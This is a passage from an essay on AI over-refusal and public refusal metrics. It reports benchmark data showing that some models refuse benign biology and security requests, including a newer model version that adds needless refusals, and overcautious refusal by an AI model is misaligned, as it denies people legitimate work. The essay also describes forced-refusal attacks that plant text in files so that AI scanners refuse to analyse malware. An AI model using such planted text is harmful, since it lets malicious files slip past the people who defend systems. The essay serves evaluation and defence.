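The finished prompts would be of limited use for making a model refuse other people's requests. Each is a complete request, whereas an attacker usually needs text that still causes a refusal when it appears beside someone else's question or inside a long file. The prompts might help an attacker who needs innocent-looking text, for example to get past a filter that removes obvious references to weapons. So published over-refusal material may become more useful to attackers as scanners get better at catching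 crude attempts like GuardBreaker.

### What the researchers said about misuse

Wu and colleagues said very little about this possibility. They answered "NA" to the NeurIPS checklist's question about safeguards, saying that their datasets were safe and posed no risk of misuse. They answered "Yes" when asked whether they discussed both positive and negative effects on society, but they mentioned only positive ones in their explanation. Their code and data are public.

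Zhang and colleagues considered the harm more carefully, since their paper is about an attack. They warn in the introduction that blocking people's requests could cause economic losses or even harm public health. But in their ethical statement, they stress that, unlike a jailbreak, their method can't help anyone produce malicious content. They also say that users can remove the threat by inspecting their software and its configuration files, and they promise to release everything needed to reproduce the work.

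Both teams judged the danger mainly by whether the text involved was harmful. That test is sensible for jailbreaks, where the danger lies in the model's answer, but it works badly when the model is supposed to check something. A scanner that refuses to read a malicious file produces no harmful text, but the file may still reach its target. Inspecting configuration files wouldn't help either, because the attacker's text arrives inside the file the scanner is meant to examine.

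This doesn't mean that either team should have withheld its work. The EVOREFUSE training data made a Llama model refuse fewer harmless requests without making it less safe overall, and developers can't defend against forced refusals if nobody studies them. But "NA" was the wrong answer for a program that searches for text that models will refuse. Wu and colleagues could have acknowledged the possible misuse and explained why they expected the benefits to be greater, as Muhamed and colleagues did for their benchmark.

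### Treating a missing answer as a warning

The most important defence is to run further checks whenever an AI tool produces no output, which doesn't require a better model. ESET recommends this, and also that no single model should have sole authority to decide that code is safe. Zscaler similarly advises that a scanner should escalate a file it refuses to analyse and never clear it. Under this rule, the comment in GuardBreaker would draw attention to the script instead of hiding it.

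ESET notes that attackers might deliberately steer AI tools towards steps that need human review, and take advantage of the delay. Suppose someone uploads 1,000 harmless files containing planted text, and a scanner refuses half of them. If every refusal goes to an analyst, the analysts have 500 extra files to read, and a malicious one may wait in the queue. The scanner should therefore hold refused files until someone has checked them, and automated tools should do as much of the checking as possible.

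Planted text is easy to find. Fetterman points out that it has to be readable for a language model to act on it, so other software can always detect it. A request for help with a weapon is very suspicious in a script presented as an installer for ordinary software. But some innocent files contain similar text, including the prompt sets researchers publish to test refusals. Teams that release these prompts could help by keeping them in clearly labelled data files, separate from the code.

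A second model can also take over when the first refuses. Cisco Talos suggests software that detects refusals and sends the refused requests to a smaller model that the organisation controls and that doesn't have the same restrictions. Attackers would then have to stop or mislead both models. The organisation has to maintain the second model and restrict who can use it, since it may also answer requests that the first was right to refuse.

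Making a model less sensitive to warnings is riskier. The robot researchers tried seven sets of defensive instructions on four models, and every defence that reduced false stops also weakened the response to real hazards. Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem with two existing defences against their attack. With those defences in place, the safeguards caught less than 30% of unsafe content. File scanners should be easier to protect than robots, which have to act on some of the warnings they hear, because a scanner never has to follow instructions from the file it is examining. Fetterman therefore recommends building scanners to treat any text in a sample as evidence.

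Organisations also need to notice when refusals become more common. Frichette advises programmers to set up alerts for sudden increases and to isolate conversations that keep producing refusals. Cisco Talos recommends that security teams measure how often their models refuse. Both recommendations require a refusal metric, and a public one would save each team from designing its own.

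## What safety evaluation gains from public refusal metrics

A developer can raise a model's refusal rate by making it decline more requests, so evaluators also need to know whether it declines the right ones. Three benchmarks from 2026 measured this in biology and computer security, where a researcher and an attacker may make nearly the same request.

### Why a model that refuses everything looks safe

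Suppose two models each receive 100 hazardous requests and 100 benign ones. Model A refuses all 200. Model B refuses 90 of the hazardous requests and 10 of the benign ones.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate on hazardous requests | 100% | 90% |
| Refusal rate on benign requests | 100% | 10% |
| Refusal rate on all requests | 100% | 50% |
| Hazardous rate minus benign rate | 0 | 0.80 |

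Model A has the higher refusal rate whether the test contains only hazardous requests or a mix of hazardous and benign ones, but a program that ignored its input could refuse just as often. The last row gives Youden's J, a statistic that is 1 for a model that refuses every hazardous request and no benign ones, and 0 for a model whose refusals are unrelated to whether a request is hazardous. Models that refuse everything, nothing or at random all score 0.

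J gives both error rates equal weight, so it can't determine on its own which model to deploy. If 100 of every 100,000 requests are hazardous, Model A stops ten more of them than Model B but also refuses 89,910 more benign requests, or about 9,000 for each additional hazardous request it stops. Almost nobody would accept that many needless refusals to prevent one rude poem, but some people would accept them to prevent help with a pandemic. Evaluators should therefore report both error rates alongside J.

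### How refusal rates misrank models

Weidener and colleagues used J in the May 2026 RefusalBench for biology. Their 141 prompts form 47 sets of three, and the prompts in each set describe the same protein-design task with different targets: a harmless human protein (the benign tier), a protein from a dangerous pathogen (the borderline tier), and a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled organisms (the dual-use tier). Because the task stays the same, a difference in refusals should come from the target. They sent every prompt to 19 models five times. In this table, J is the dual-use refusal rate minus the benign refusal rate.

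| Model | All prompts refused | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.038 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100.0% | 0.234 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75.0% | 32.9% | 100.0% | 0.671 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.787 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.004 |

Kimi K2.6 refused more than any other model but barely distinguished between the tiers, much like Model A. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, although it ranked seventh by refusal rate.

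The Claude results show how a refusal rate can hide a regression. Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had usually answered, and 21 of them were benign. Both versions refused every dual-use prompt, so the extra caution had no benefit on this test. Weidener and colleagues didn't test resistance to jailbreaks, where the newer version might have been better.

J also depends on which requests evaluators count as hazardous. When Weidener and colleagues replaced the dual-use prompts with their 15 control prompts, which were more clearly harmful, J rose from 0.132 to 0.922 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and fell from 0.379 to 0.064 for GPT-5.4 Mini.

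Some of the labels are debatable too. One dual-use prompt asks for a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin, and refusing it improves a model's J. But *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) classifies a similar request about a cobra toxin as legitimate research because it resembles work on antivenoms. Refusing both requests would improve a model's score on one benchmark and lower it on the other. A better formula can't resolve this disagreement because it is about policy.

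A count of refusals also leaves out partial compliance, where a model hedges but still gives some help. Nine of the 18 leading models in RefusalBench refused fewer than half of the dual-use prompts and partly complied with at least 10%. Gemini 3.1 Pro directly refused 6.4% and partly complied with 64.3%. Weidener and colleagues haven't yet assessed how useful the partial answers would be to someone planning harm.

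Partial answers may become more common. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) compares o3, which OpenAI trained to refuse harmful requests, with GPT-5 Thinking, which it trained to keep its output safe. A model trained the second way can give the harmless part of an answer, so its refusal rate is a weaker measure of its safety.

### Hazards hidden in attached files

For BioSecBench-Refusal, 14 experts wrote 107 tasks for AI agents, which work through several steps using files and software. The 61 routine tasks come from published research and often contain alarming words. The 46 "red-team" tasks are fictional and conceal a hazard in attached data. In one, a user requests help producing a protein, and only someone who examines the sequence file would discover that the protein is toxic.

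Wintermute and colleagues tested 16 configurations, each pairing a model with the software that runs it. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the red-team tasks. Nearly every configuration refused the routine tasks more often than the red-team tasks.

The experts kept obviously alarming words out of the red-team tasks, which partly explains this result. The result still suggests that safeguards respond more to the wording of a request than to the biology, which is a serious weakness against people who disguise what they want. It doesn't show that models generally refuse ordinary biology more than dangerous biology.

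Wintermute and colleagues also point out that configurations with high refusal rates on one type of task had high rates on the other, with a correlation of 0.91. They take this to mean that surface wording triggers the refusals on both. The correlation is weak evidence for that, because it would also arise if some companies were stricter than others.

In most configurations, the provider's filter caused more refusals than the model did. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of attempts at routine tasks, while the model declined 4%. When a filter acts first, evaluators also can't see what the model would have done.

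The researchers then asked agents to judge whether each task was acceptable instead of doing it. GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused between 14.5% and 19.6% of the red-team tasks, compared with 13% before. The improvement is small and based on few unblocked attempts. In one configuration, GPT-5.5 also rejected 20% of the routine tasks, so it may have become more likely to refuse any task without getting better at recognizing harmful ones.

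Current safeguards look better in other tests. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), researchers disguised the purpose of a task about evading DNA order screening, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 still refused every time. However, the two Claude models also refused more than half of the attempts at another task, so general caution may partly explain their results. SecureBio found that most general-access models seldom refused legitimate science on its BioTIER benchmark. Overly cautious models mostly refused questions close to dangerous topics, not biology in general.

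The people who built BioSecBench-Refusal have an interest in its results. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes Patrick Boyle, one of the benchmark's authors, who describes using leading models for bioengineering as a daily experience "of frustration". LatchBio, which helped build the benchmark, also sells safety audits and adversarial testing, according to its *Latch Biosecurity*. These interests are a good reason to want unconnected researchers to repeat the test, though they don't make the findings wrong.

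### Refusals as a request approaches a working attack

CyberDualEval tests whether models become more likely to refuse as a request gets closer to a working attack. For each of its 430 vulnerable programs, Saebo and colleagues asked models to explain the flaw, write a proof of concept and write a working exploit. Experts rated the proofs of concept from 1, for one that merely triggers the flaw, to 4, for one that achieves an attacker's aim with little or no further work. The main analysis treats requests for explanations, and for proofs of concept rated 1 or 2, as safe, which gives 587 safe requests and 703 risky ones.

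None of the ten models distinguished well between safe and risky proofs of concept. Five of the seven closed models refused all of them, while the three open-weight models refused at most ten requests of any kind. Of the other two closed models, GPT-5.6 Terra refused 3.8% of the safe ones and 12.8% of the risky ones, the largest increase for any model. Claude Opus 4.8 refused more of the safe ones (93.0%) than the risky ones (75.8%).

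Saebo and colleagues summarise performance with a score they call refusal quality:

refusal quality = correct compliance rate + correct refusal rate − 1

This is equivalent to Youden's J, because the correct compliance rate is 1 minus the refusal rate on safe requests. GPT-6 Astra had the best score, 0.724. But a model that followed a fixed rule, explaining every flaw and refusing everything else, would comply with 430 of the 587 safe requests, refuse every risky one, and score 0.733. GPT-6 Astra differed from this rule only in refusing five requests for explanations. Its refusals therefore depended on the type of request, not on how dangerous the particular proof of concept was.

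Pairs of experts agreed only 82.4% of the time on whether a proof of concept was safe or risky, so even a model that judged risk well would lose some points. But disagreement among the experts can't explain why five models refused every proof of concept.

Provider filters mattered even more here than in biology, causing 99.5% of the closed models' 5,614 refusals, counting cases where the service switched to a different model. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a general safety benchmark, reports that filters blocked every harmful prompt sent to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, so their perfect scores didn't measure how the models themselves would respond. A developer who wants to reduce over-refusal needs to know where the refusals come from, because retraining a model won't change a filter that blocks prompts before they reach it.

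### Reporting results before and after safeguards

A refusal rate doesn't show what a model could do if its safeguards failed. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, therefore argue that companies should test a version that never refuses as well as the version they release. The authors, who work at FAR.AI, describe four possible outcomes:

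| | Model reliably refuses dangerous requests | Model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous abilities found** | Probably safe to release, even with open weights | May be safe now, but needs better safeguards before it becomes more capable |
| **Dangerous abilities found** | May be safe as a restricted, hosted service if the weights are secure | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

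FAR.AI's summary, *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, illustrates the idea with four older models. OpenAI's o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each complied with less than 15% of dangerous chemistry requests, so they would score similarly on a refusal metric. But o1 scored 70–75% on a test of related knowledge, against 55% for Claude and 45% for Gemini, so losing its safeguards would matter more. GPT-4o had about the same knowledge as o1 and complied with half of the dangerous requests. FAR.AI had no access to versions without safeguards, so it estimated ability with questions mild enough for the released models to answer.

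When Bowen and colleagues surveyed company reports in early 2025, OpenAI had published results for o1 both with safeguards in place and from a version that seldom refused. Anthropic had published only results from a version that seldom refused, and Google had published only results with safeguards in place. Meta had published only one vague sentence about whether Llama 3.1 helped malicious users.

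Publishing both results in detail could show attackers which models are most worth attacking. Bowen and colleagues' proposal largely avoids this problem by allowing independent scrutiny without full publication. Companies would have to give their results to approved government bodies, and the public would learn at least whether a model had crossed set danger thresholds.

### Which gains depended on publication

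A developer could have learned much of this in private. Any company can compute J for its own model. Several major companies used ABC-Bench and cited it in reports on their models from 2025, before the benchmark's paper came out in June 2026. If the only aim were to help developers find faults in their own models, sharing a metric confidentially would often be enough.

Comparing developers privately is harder because refusal rates depend on the test conditions. Weidener and colleagues gave five models four alternative sets of general instructions. Refusal rates varied by at most 6.7 percentage points for the two Anthropic models, but by 26.7 to 86.7 points for the other three. A company that chose its own instructions could make some models look strict or permissive, so an independent evaluator needs to test every model in the same way.

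Public refusal metrics can be useful even when the prompts stay private. Wintermute and colleagues published only two example tasks but could still compare models from four companies. LatchBio later retested Grok 4.6 on the restricted benchmark and found that the version then in service was much better than earlier ones and the best it had tested. It isn't clear whether the earlier results led to the improvement, but outsiders learned about it without seeing the hazardous tasks.

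Correcting a benchmark's errors requires more openness. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) shows that researchers often copy published labels, including wrong ones, into new benchmarks. Land's method flags items that models answer in suspicious patterns. Of the flagged items, 81% had a wrong or subjective label, compared with 3% of the rest.

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) looked for faulty tasks, then measured how removing them affected models' scores. It could measure the effect only for five benchmarks that had public scores for each item. Removing just the tasks with major faults changed the scores enough to matter for rankings.

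Neither audit covered refusals, but labels in refusal benchmarks can be wrong too. Two biology benchmarks, RefusalBench and BioSecBench-Refusal, treat toxin-binding proteins differently, and readers can notice this because both teams printed example prompts. Readers can also check the rest of RefusalBench's main prompts, but not the rest of BioSecBench-Refusal's.

### Training to a public test

Developers can train on public prompts by accident as well as on purpose, because they collect training data from the same internet where researchers publish benchmarks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that 96% of the test examples in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and 85% of those in OpenBookQA, a science benchmark, had leaked into training data. It proposes recomputing each score with every leaked example marked wrong. Both benchmarks measure ability, but refusal prompts can leak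 the same way.

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, found signs of the same problem in models that filter harmful requests. Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall accuracy of the ten filters tested, but it scored 91.0% on public prompts and only 33.8% on new ones. The score of IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell by only 6.5 points. Someone choosing a filter by its public score could pick one that does badly on unfamiliar requests.

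Young suggests that the filters' developers may have trained them on public tests. But many of the new prompts disguised harmful requests as professional work, so those prompts may have been harder. A fairer test would compare public prompts with similar private ones, as FORTRESS allows.

AIR-BENCH Live generates new prompts to replace ageing ones. On a scale from 0 (full compliance) to 1 (refusal), the new English prompts lowered scores by an average of 0.06 across 14 models. DeepSeek V3.2 fell by 0.20 and Kimi K2 by 0.19, while two models scored slightly higher. These results show that a score on an old public test can make a model look safer than it is. Training on the old prompts isn't the only possible explanation for the drop, because the new ones were also more realistic and some added an appeal to authority.

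### When everyone copies a bad metric

A public metric can also spread its errors. An inaccurate judge model used privately by one company misleads only that company, but if hundreds of researchers download it, their results may agree because they share the same mistake.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) suggests that a jailbreak attack can appear to improve because judge models wrongly label more of its outputs as harmful, not because it gets more harmful answers. The paper tested judge models against 6,442 human-verified samples and found that they did only slightly better than chance on average. Their labels match human labels much more often on ordinary refusals, but attacks can produce strange text that the judges misclassify.

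The researchers correct a reported success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of its "success" labels that are right. If a judge labels 60% of attempts as successes and half of those labels are right, the corrected rate is 30%. This correction removes false successes but doesn't add the real ones the judge missed, so the true rate could be higher.

Publishing a metric with its error rates, measured on the kinds of replies it will judge, helps other researchers avoid trusting it too much. This is especially important for a refusal rate, because people who see a single percentage may not ask what it leaves out.

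### When another paper adds knowledge

The benefits of publishing also depend on whether a paper teaches evaluators anything new. The April 2025 essay *Do not write that jailbreak paper* complains that jailbreak research has become a contest for slightly higher success rates. It advises researchers to ask whether they will discover a new kind of vulnerability or just a better way to exploit a known one. It argues that jailbreaks are useful for evaluating safeguards, but that the field still tests models with an early automated attack rather than its marginally better successors.

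The essay compares jailbreaks with buffer overflows, in which a program writes data beyond the memory set aside for it. After an influential early paper on exploiting these flaws, the valuable work introduced fundamentally different attacks or defences, and researchers didn't publish hundreds of papers on minor variations.

The same standard is useful for refusal metrics. RefusalBench showed that a model could refuse more often while discriminating less well, and CyberDualEval showed that refusals were barely related to how dangerous a proof of concept was. Both findings could change what a developer does. Another ranking of models by refusal rate on familiar prompts would add much less, but it would still give developers a public test to train on and attackers a list of permissive models.

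A metric can be worth publishing even if it reveals no new weakness, because repeating an old test on new models can show whether a known problem has improved. Researchers can do this by updating an existing benchmark, without releasing new hazardous prompts.
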